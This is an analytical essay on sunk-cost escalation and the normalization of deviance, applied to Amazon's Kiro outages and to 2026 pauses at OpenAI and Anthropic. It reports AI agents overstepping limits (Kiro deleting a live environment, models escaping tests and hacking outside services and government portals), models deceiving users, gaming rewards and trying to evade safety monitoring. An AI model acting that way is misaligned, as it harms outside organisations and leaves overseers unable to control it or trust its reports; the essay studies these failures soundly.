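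Large tests with real choices have sometimes found no effect. Roth and colleagues describe a computer game by Friedman and others (2007) in which players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, and mostly ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. Ashraf and others (2010) sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at different prices, and those who paid more did not use it more. Roth and colleagues reply that buyers could store the purifier, so they had little reason to use it right away.

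Roth and colleagues combined 100 samples from studies published between 1976 and 2013. They measured each effect as the difference between people with high and low sunk costs, divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.50 overall and 0.44 for decisions about whether to put more money into a project. If answers follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.44 means a random person with high sunk costs would commit more than a random person with low ones about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

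The evidence establishes an average effect of past spending, but not that a trillion dollars has a stronger effect than a million. Most studies compared only two levels of spending, and when a study had more, Roth and colleagues usually merged them. Results also varied much more than chance would explain, and many of the project studies did not separate past spending from other influences. Only three of the project samples consisted of people outside universities who were used to making economic decisions. The effect on project decisions was stronger when more time had passed since the first investment, so how long a firm has been spending on AI might matter more than how much it has spent.

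In a meta-analysis of escalation as a whole, Sleesman and colleagues (2012) grouped its causes into features of the project, the decision-maker's psychology, social pressures and the structure of the organisation. Past spending is only one of these causes. A firm with very large investments may also have announced them publicly and kept the same executives in charge of them for years, and either could cause escalation regardless of the amount invested.

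### Attempts to repeat the experiments

Recent replications leave Staw's result in doubt. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated the original materials into Polish and analysed answers from 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had. Participants gave more to successful divisions and less to failing ones, whether or not they had made the first decision. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect of 0.26 standard deviations.

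Staw had asked students who made the first decision to justify it in writing. Białek and colleagues left this step out because they thought it would also improve memory of the decision, but the change could have mattered. If self-justification causes escalation, defending a choice in writing might increase the escalation. Executives have to defend their investments to boards and shareholders, so the omitted step may resemble corporate life more closely than the rest of the task.

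Other replication attempts have been more favourable. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists Białek's study as a failure and a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed.

In a simpler test, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had participants do real work to earn a lottery ticket. Participants could then exchange it for one that was better in every way, but 23% kept the original. The endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more because they own it, accounted for about a third of this. For mental effort, however, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report that direct replications of an earlier effect failed.

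The sunk cost effect may also depend on the kind of experiment. Białek and colleagues cite work by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed the effect in imaginary scenarios and the reverse in a task that recorded their actual behaviour. Most of what we know about escalation comes from imaginary scenarios, so the average in the meta-analysis is a doubtful guide to how strongly an executive would react with real money.

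### Escalation inside companies

Evidence from real organisations is more realistic, but it makes it harder to tell which cause was at work. Ross and Staw (1993) studied the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, New York. The local electricity company planned the plant in the 1960s at an estimated cost of about $75 million. It abandoned the plant in 1989, after the cost had passed $5 billion and before the plant had entered commercial service. Ross and Staw attribute the company's persistence to the project's economics, managers' psychology, the company's internal workings and outside politics.

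The company also had ordinary financial reasons to continue. A finished plant could earn money from customers for decades, while an abandoned one might leave shareholders to pay for it. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that most convincing examples of sunk cost bias involve organisations and probably have causes other than psychology, such as competition. Shoreham is consistent with that view, since several causes pushed the company to continue.

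Heavy spending can also affect people outside the company. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear executive who wanted to get more plants under construction before protesters noticed. He expected that once the industry had a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground, "no one in their right mind will stop us." His plan was a deliberate strategy rather than an error in judgment. An AI firm could likewise hope that regulators and customers will tolerate more incidents once they depend on its data centres and agents.

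The best evidence that managers' personal attachment matters comes from Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), which followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. When senior executives left, their banks became more likely to set money aside for bad loans and to write them off. Changes on the board of directors had no such effect. This fits self-justification, because executives are more involved in lending than directors are and so have more reason to defend old loans.

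However, new executives may also write off bad loans immediately because their predecessors then take the blame and their own later results look better. A new head of an AI product might withdraw a faulty agent for the same reason. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested the role of responsibility in a working organisation and found conditional support for the idea that people escalate less when someone else made the original decision.

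Software projects are a closer comparison to AI. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) surveyed information systems auditors and estimated that 30–40% of software projects showed some escalation. Of the several theories they compared, approach-avoidance theory best distinguished the projects that escalated from those that did not. In this theory, the pull of a goal that seems near competes with the cost of continuing. The result supports nearness to completion as a better explanation of escalation than the amount spent, although the auditors were describing projects from memory and already knew how they had ended.

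In all these cases the organisation mainly risked money, whether its own, its customers' or its shareholders'. Spending another $10 million on a late software project is a bad investment, but the project does not delete anyone's files while managers decide whether to continue.

### From spending more to accepting more harm

The experiments measure how much more money people will commit, not how willing they are to tolerate incidents, and the two can move in opposite directions. A manager who is strongly attached to an agent might refuse to abandon it but pay for a thorough repair, better monitoring and a team to review its actions. In Staw's experiment, that spending would count as escalation because it puts more money into a failing project, even though it would make customers safer.

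A pause also differs from the choices in these experiments. Cancelling the radar plane turns the money spent into a certain loss, whereas a firm that switches an agent off for ten days still has the agent and expects to use it again. Loss framing and dislike of waste should therefore influence a pause less than a permanent withdrawal. A manager's wish to prove a past decision right could influence both, since even a short pause is a public admission that something went wrong.

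Past spending most plausibly leads to harm by giving managers mistaken beliefs. The students in Arkes and Blumer's study were more optimistic about a project that already had money in it. Suppose attachment to a project leads a manager to underestimate by 20% how many incidents a repair would prevent. In the pause model, the firm should act above 1.37 preventable incidents per million tasks, but this manager would not act until the true figure reached 1.71. The firm would have become more tolerant of incidents without anyone deciding to accept more harm. However, the students were judging commercial success, so their results don't show that people misjudge safety by the same amount.

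A few experiments test whether escalation of commitment affects ethical choices. In *The Effects of Escalating Commitment on Ethical Decision-Making*, Street and Street (2006) gave 155 business students a computerised investment task. Those in an escalation situation were more likely to choose an unethical investment. This is evidence that pressure to rescue a failing decision can weaken people's scruples, but it does not show how much harm they would accept or whether a larger past investment would make them accept more.

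*Wronging past rights* (Meyers and colleagues, 2019) reports preregistered experiments with almost 1,600 people. Participants were more willing to continue a futile and immoral action, and judged it more acceptable, when someone had already invested in it. Continuing would have brought no obvious benefit and only further harm, so hope of future profit can't easily explain the result. If the result carries over to companies, past spending could change which incidents managers consider acceptable as well as how much they spend. However, the scenarios were imaginary, and the participants didn't have to answer to customers or courts.

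Doctors, like AI executives, make decisions that put other people at risk. Białek and colleagues cite work by Turpin and others on doctors who continue an unsuccessful treatment that they would not start for another patient with the same symptoms. The doctors may be influenced by the effort they have already made, or they may feel that withdrawing a treatment is worse than never offering it. Executives could feel the same about switching off an agent that customers depend on. McMullen and Kier (2016) analyse the Mount Everest disaster as a case of escalation. Guides who continued towards the summit risked their clients' lives and, unlike AI executives, their own.

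People can tolerate serious harm without any sunk cost effect. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, Armstrong (1977) asked groups to play the board of a drug company whose product was killing some of its users. None of the 57 boards in the standard version withdrew the drug, and 79% tried to prevent the government from banning it. Armstrong did not vary how much the company had already spent. The players were protecting future sales and doing what they thought a board member should do. A firm that keeps a harmful AI agent running may have the same motives, in which case it would be wrong to blame its past investment.

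If past spending makes managers reinvest but does not make them accept more harm, escalation of commitment explains why firms keep funding weak products but explains little about their tolerance for deployment incidents. The work by Meyers and colleagues is a reason to take seriously the possibility that past spending also makes managers accept more harm, but there is much more evidence for reinvestment. A direct test would give experienced managers the same agent, incident and expected revenue, tell some that the firm had spent $10 million and others $1 billion, and ask when they would switch the agent off.

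### Language models as investors and advisers

Managers may ask a language model whether to continue a project, so its own tendency to escalate could affect their decisions. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. In Staw's task, the model gave a failing division $4.65 million of the $20 million when it had chosen that division itself, slightly less than when a predecessor had chosen it. As an adviser, it endorsed an executive's plan to reinvest after bad results in none of 500 trials. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, however, Barkett and colleagues counted escalation in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other advised. That result needs checking, because the average allocations reported for the two arrangements are inconsistent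 with the overall average. In the last study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, held stock options tied to it, feared for the job and was going through a divorce. It gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. The study had no comparison group without these pressures, so it can't show which of them mattered. A manager who describes a personal stake when asking for advice might therefore get a different answer from one who gives only the figures. None of the scenarios asked the model to weigh money against harm to other people.

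## How incidents come to be classified as acceptable: the Amazon outages

A firm's incident tolerance can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Before any limit applies to an event, someone has to judge whether it was an incident, how severe it was and what caused it. If they call it a minor, brief interruption caused by an engineer's mistake, it uses up little of any error budget, and nobody has a reason to restrict the AI system involved.

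In the pause model, the judgement about cause can determine whether the firm pauses the agent. The threshold in the original example was 1.37 preventable incidents per million tasks. Suppose the true rate is 4 per million, but investigators blame users for three-quarters of those incidents. The firm then records only 1 per million and leaves the agent running. If the firm attributes a share *c* of the agent's incidents to the agent, its effective threshold is *p*\*/*c*. With *c* at 0.25, the effective threshold is 5.48 per million, four times the one that managers believe they are applying.

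Blaming a user is not always lenient. If engineers do have too much access to important systems, reducing it may prevent more harm than pausing the agent would.

### Normalization of deviance at NASA

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known account of how people come to accept warning signs. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings should have sealed it in. Under the original design, hot gas should never have reached the rings, but engineers had been finding heat damage on O-rings since 1981.

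Vaughan found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, repeatedly went through the same five steps:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as a burnt ring.
2. They formally acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought.
3. They reviewed the evidence, using tests and calculations.
4. They formally accepted the risk, because the evidence suggested that the joint would still work.
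5. The shuttle flew.

Each safe shuttle flight became evidence for the next review. After the damage in 1981, engineers cut deeper grooves into test rings, found that the rings still sealed, and concluded that they had a margin of safety. Damage became more frequent in 1984, and they accepted it because it was within the range they had already seen and tested. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they discovered that gas had got past the first ring, but they relied on the second as a backup. That April, the first ring in one joint burned through and the second was damaged. NASA then placed a formal constraint on further launches, but a manager waived it before each later flight.

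Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no great harm. In her account, managers mostly followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly risk the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Each decision looked reasonable in light of the one before. The pressure to keep flying still mattered, because it shaped how much risk people considered normal. Senior managers also received shorter and less worrying versions of what the engineers knew.

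On the evening before the last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting for warmer weather, but they could not prove that cold was dangerous. The discussion had focused on flights with damaged rings, and those flights alone showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also considered the flights without damage. All four launches with joints at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above.

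The pattern recurred with another shuttle, Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. NASA had come to treat foam damage mainly as a repair job between flights because the earlier shuttles had all survived it. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers asked for a study but did not class the event as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required a formal resolution. Columbia launched three months later. The board compared its findings with Vaughan's and concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the first accident.

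### How it differs from escalation

Escalation of commitment starts from money or effort already invested, whereas normalization of deviance requires only repeated warning signs that don't end in disaster, so it could happen at a firm that had spent almost nothing on its agent. A change of managers may weaken escalation, but a new manager still inherits the predecessor's idea of a normal incident, often through written rules and old reviews.

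Investment could still contribute indirectly, because heavier use gives a firm more experience of near misses. That experience is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent has exceeded its permissions 30 times without serious harm, the chance of serious harm the next time could still be about one in ten.

### The Kiro interruption

Amazon launched Kiro, an AI agent that writes and changes software, in July 2025. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a November memo that made Kiro the recommended tool for Amazon's engineers and ruled out support for additional AI coding tools from other companies. Peter DeSantis, a senior executive at the cloud division AWS, and Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind the retail business, signed the memo.

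Amazon also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* presents this as a target for Kiro alone, but the Financial Times describes it as a target for AI coding in general. Amazon also had a commercial interest in Kiro because it sells the tool to other companies.

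In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro make changes to an AWS system, and Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, went down for 13 hours. Employees and the company classify almost every part of the event differently.

| Question | Employees, according to the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | An "extremely limited" interruption to one service in one region |
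| What caused it? | Engineers let an AI agent act without intervention or a second person's approval | A misconfigured role gave an engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Did AI matter? | The outages were "entirely foreseeable" | It was a coincidence, and any tool or manual action could have done the same |
| Had it happened before? | Yes, in an outage involving Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool | No second event affected AWS |

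The two accounts of the cause, "user error" and "AI error", may both be correct. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, but a person or a more cautious agent with the same permissions might have chosen a smaller repair. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same access. An access rule that is safe enough for people can be unsafe for an agent that works faster and chooses drastic solutions more often. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, lists the incident as an outage in which Kiro was reportedly implicated, and its entry includes the report *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026).

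Amazon has the better case on severity. It said the interruption affected one of its 39 regions and brought no customer inquiries, and that computing, storage and databases kept working. The AWS outage of October 2025 was far worse. But an incident that does little harm can still reveal a serious risk. The same agent with the same permissions might have deleted something essential to customers, just as a burnt O-ring on a successful flight was a sign that a joint might fail.

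The disagreement over a second event also depends on which incidents are counted. Amazon told the Financial Times that the other incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". A day later, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". In a statement to a technology news site, printed in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS said that new safeguards followed "these events", in the plural. All three statements could be true if the other incident affected only an internal system. Even so, a firm that leaves out events no customer noticed will miss many of its least damaging warnings. Amazon's stated practice is better, since its Correction of Error process is supposed to review incidents regardless of their effect on customers.

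After the December incident, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access, which is the power to change systems that customers are using. The measures were in place when the story appeared in February, about nine weeks after the incident. The Stack points out that Amazon did not define a "peer" or say whether the rule covered access by agents. Engineers already normally needed a second person's approval, so the new rule may mostly have closed a gap in an existing rule.

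According to The Decoder, these measures cast doubt on Amazon's claim of user error. That inference is weak, because a firm that sincerely blamed its access controls would also tighten them. AWS restricted what its engineers could do with Kiro but did not pause or withdraw it, which indicates some tolerance for such incidents.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Early in March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. More than 22,000 users reported problems, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a single week.

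Treadwell asked staff to attend a weekly meeting that is normally optional. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes the meeting's briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault spread widely. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". It also required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. According to Roytburg, someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

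Amazon disputed most of this. It acknowledged only one recent incident involving AI tools, in which an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again blamed user error, and added that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. It denied that AI-written code had caused any of the incidents, denied introducing new approval requirements, and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

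Part of this disagreement comes from counting different things. According to Roytburg, the original note referred to a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, whereas Amazon's reply covers a few outages in one week. "AI-assisted changes" is also a wider category than "AI-written code". An engineer who follows an agent's bad advice and types the command by hand has made an AI-assisted change, but the AI has written no code. The note and the reply could therefore both be accurate, but the note would be more useful for deciding how far to trust the tools.

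AI's involvement in one of four incidents is also weak evidence about whether it makes failures more likely. Suppose engineers use AI for half of all changes. If AI has no effect on risk, the chance that exactly one of four incidents involves it is 25%. If AI doubles the risk of each change, the chance is still about 10%. As with the O-rings, investigators would need to know about the changes that went well.

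Staff cuts are another possible cause. Amazon eliminated 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, after about 14,000 the previous October. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units dealing with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon disputes. If the engineers are right, blaming the outages on AI would also have misclassified them.

### The sign-off rule and the usage target since March

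It is unclear whether the senior sign-off rule ever took effect. The Financial Times found it in Treadwell's note, and Amazon told Rogelberg the next day that engineers did not need such approval. Amazon may have dropped the plan, or the note may have described a narrower rule.

Other controls are better documented. The HR Digest quotes Treadwell's plan to add "controlled friction" to changes to the most important parts of the shopping site, followed by more durable safeguards, some of which would use AI agents. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a temporary programme that would have ended around June. Amazon has not shown publicly which controls outlasted the programme.

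Reviews by colleagues may also get weaker with repetition. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) reports that in June, Amazon's top security engineer argued that human oversight of AI breaks down when people have to approve one action after another. That is reason to doubt that peer review alone would stop the next deletion, and it may explain why Treadwell also wanted automatic safeguards.

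The usage target appears to have outlasted the sign-off rule. In May 2026 Amazon closed Kirorank, an internal leaderboard that scored employees by their activity on Kiro, after some employees used agents for pointless tasks to climb it. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," Treadwell told staff, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. The target of more than 80% was still in place then. Around the same time, Amazon gave its engineers access to two competing tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson said that 83% of Amazon's engineers were using Kiro.

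In October Amazon revised its guidance for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026), a senior Amazon engineer, in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls measures such as AI usage "deeply flawed" and warns that they can do damage if managers treat them as targets. But he also says that they correlate well with useful output, and the company still uses them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that Terkowitz encourages managers to compare the lightest and heaviest AI users on their teams. Engineers who find that AI does not help their work should document why, and Amazon will treat this as "a finding, not a failing". The memo discusses cost and needless complexity as the dangers of chasing usage. These are different from the danger of an agent deleting a live system.

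### Did pressure to use AI shape the classification?

Amazon may have had too much at stake to blame its own product. In March 2026 it expected to spend $200 billion on capital projects that year, up from $131 billion in 2025, and AWS earned about 60% of its operating profit. Customers might hesitate to give Kiro access to their systems if Amazon admitted that the tool had deleted one of Amazon's own. Blaming permissions avoids that problem because it makes safety depend on how the customer sets up the tool.

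Usage targets could add to this pressure from below. An engineer who has to show regular use has a reason to let an agent handle a task that would be safer to do by hand, and little reason to report any trouble the agent causes. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon told employees that their usage would not count in performance reviews, but several feared that managers watched it anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. An employee told 404 Media about cheating on the leaderboard after managers complained of too little AI use. The employees who inflated their scores mostly wasted computing power. These accounts show that some staff felt pressure, but not that it led anyone to give Kiro excessive permissions in December.

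On the other reading, Amazon classified the incidents correctly and responded well. The Kiro interruption could not have happened without excessive permissions, and correcting them protects the company from careless people and faulty scripts as well as from agents. AWS tightened its controls after the interruption even though it had done little harm, and the retail business announced new controls within days of its worst outage. Treadwell's conduct also counts against the idea of a cover-up. He had signed the memo promoting Kiro, so by Staw's theory he should have been among the slowest to blame AI, yet his briefing listed AI as a factor.

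The second reading fits the handling of the December event better. NASA's managers kept flying with a known fault, whereas AWS tried to correct its fault. The March incident also happened in another part of the company and involved bad advice instead of excessive access. Two different faults, each followed by new controls, do not amount to normalization of deviance. The March briefing is still troubling, because it described safeguards for AI as unfinished about three months after AWS had seen what an unsupervised agent could do. Either the retail business did not learn the lesson of the December event, or the lesson was too narrow to help there. The official finding of "user error" could have contributed, since it would have given managers elsewhere no reason to review their own use of agents.

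Commercial pressure shows more in Amazon's public statements than in its engineers' actions. Amazon described the tool's role as a "coincidence", which is a strong word when the tool chose to delete the environment, and Amazon has an obvious motive for using that word because it sells the tool. But that motive comes from expected sales of Kiro and other AI services, not from past spending, so the case is not evidence that the size of Amazon's investment changed its judgement.

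Amazon's internal records could largely settle the matter:

- AWS wrote an internal postmortem on the December interruption. If it listed Kiro's choice as a cause and recommended limits on agents, the public statements left out what engineers believed. If it dealt only with permissions and predates the press inquiries, the user-error explanation was probably sincere.
- The editing history of the March briefing would show who removed the reference to AI and why. An engineer correcting a mistaken count would support Amazon's account. A request from the public relations or Kiro sales teams would not.
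- Amazon has said it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Its change logs could test this by comparing incidents per 1,000 changes with and without AI, for similar systems and engineers with similar permissions.
- Older incident reviews would show how Amazon classifies failures of ordinary software. It blamed the AWS outage of October 2025 on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget. If reviewers usually name the script when a script with excessive access deletes something, but name the engineer when an agent does, they are applying a more lenient standard to AI.
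- Records of exceptions to peer review would show whether the new controls lasted. The pressure reading predicts more exceptions in teams that are behind on their usage targets, and fewer after Amazon relaxes those targets.

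## What AI developers did after incidents in 2026

Amazon kept selling Kiro after its incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose computing commitments are far larger relative to their income, stopped some of their work in 2026, in some cases for several weeks. They mostly paused training, after incidents that mostly happened in training or testing, and a firm that pauses training can keep selling the models it already has. The pauses are therefore only weak evidence against the idea that heavy investment makes a firm more tolerant of deployment incidents.

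### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, along with four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July (Fortune, 2026). No customer was using the models, so this was a testing incident, but it harmed outsiders.

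Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had some warning. According to Forlini, the agents had been working together for months, apparently without the staff knowing. OpenAI continued the work that ended in the breach despite the early signs. Such signs are easier to recognize in hindsight, though, and OpenAI did act on some of them. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes a model built for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI therefore paused access to the model and used the failures to write new tests.

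After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused research use of its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon let them run code again under tighter restrictions, then reviewed the remaining work job by job.

A second problem arose on 7 August with Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety policy from December 2023, defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model could attack well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

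On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the fullest account of the response. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn a reward) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant amount of work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI said the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. According to Forlini, this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety.

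Under the new rules, staff are also expected to pause an activity when the monitoring system alerts them to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A single unexplained alarm is therefore enough to pause work, whereas an error budget lets work continue until failures add up to a limit.

Monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. With a fixed number of computers, this reduces the amount of monitored work completed by about 17% (1 − 1/1.2). Over a year, permanent monitoring therefore reduces the work it covers by as much as a halt of about 61 days would, more than four times the length of the two-week pause. The true figure varies by task, and some computing is not monitored.

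Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. That was 27 days after the company said the model might be critically dangerous. By then OpenAI had said outright that Astra had reached the threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. OpenAI initially limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers and warned other users that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks.

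### The second pause and the withheld model

On Friday 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. A few hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The incidents did not appear to involve nonpublic information. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again.

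Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes OpenAI's pause in frontier training to a research model that had gained limited internet access in September, so the government websites may not have been the main cause. OpenAI said it had contained that incident. It then barred internet access, set teams of agents to look for weaknesses in their own restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, three weeks before the company announced it.

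OpenAI's training pause lasted six days if it began with the announcement. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an automated summary of a report in The Verge, dates the start to 20 September, which would make it 11 days. If the earlier date is right, OpenAI stopped before the public had heard anything, which matters for judging its motives.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that may have been its most expensive. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the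 main improvement was supposed to be in handling tasks without human help. Customers who leave an agent alone are the most exposed if it exceeds its instructions, so the fault affected the feature OpenAI hoped to sell.

OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1 the day before DevDay, its conference for software developers, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for accepting these consequences but objects to a private company making the decision at all.

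A firm can cancel a release much more easily when it can keep most of what it paid for. OpenAI did not have to write off the model after cancelling its release. It said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, the expensive general-purpose system that further training turns into a product. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited no more than about two months beyond the original date for a successor.

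### What did not stop

Work on customer products continued throughout the first pause, according to Forlini. OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the same week that it announced its second pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping. Gizmodo is harsher, accusing the leading laboratories of paying lip service to a slowdown while continuing to train and release models.

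On the day OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published test results for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, Jackson reports. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI continued to sell GPT-6 Astra after the results were published.

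OpenAI was slower to disclose incidents than to pause training. In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI paused training and announced new safeguards in August, when Australian officials still did not know about the breach, and told the government in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters.

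It is hard to say how many of these were deployment incidents. Jackson connects the attacks on outside organisations with OpenAI's failure to secure its models internally, which suggests research use. Condon does not specify whether the agents on US government websites were working for customers. The difference hardly matters to the organisation whose system an agent enters, but it matters for measuring incident tolerance because a firm can stop a research agent without refunding anybody.

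### Anthropic's incidents and pauses

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations run by an outside company. On 4 August the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. In all these cases the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities.

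Amazon had blamed user error for the Kiro interruption. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blamed both the company's own operational security and the models. Anthropic thought the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A firm that counts the model among the causes has to repair the model as well as the access controls.

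Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused the riskier part of its reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a system to block attempts to escape. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August.

Anthropic's public position during those weeks was less clear. Axios reported on 19 August that Anthropic considered its guardrails good enough to prevent the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks within roughly the past month, so the pause was probably under way on 19 August or had just ended. Because the pause was partial, Anthropic may have meant that it did not need a general halt. Even so, the two firms' statements in mid-August gave the impression that only OpenAI had paused anything.

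The developer had taken more expensive measures before these incidents. In February it threw away three days of training because a model had begun to game its rewards. In April it paused all changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise) for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and returned those to use only after repairing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work.

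This was close to a release freeze, since existing products kept running while new features waited. It shows that a firm with enormous computing commitments will sometimes give up growth for safety even without a public scandal. But better reliability would also have helped sales, since Claude had accounted for most of the AI disruption days Ookla counted early in the year.

To test whether its work on the training environments was worthwhile, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments it knew to be flawed, then put it through simulations, some based on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out and attack simulated systems, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment supports the freeze, but it used only flawed environments, which had been a minority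 in Anthropic's ordinary training. The company also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

### Fewer safety interventions in September

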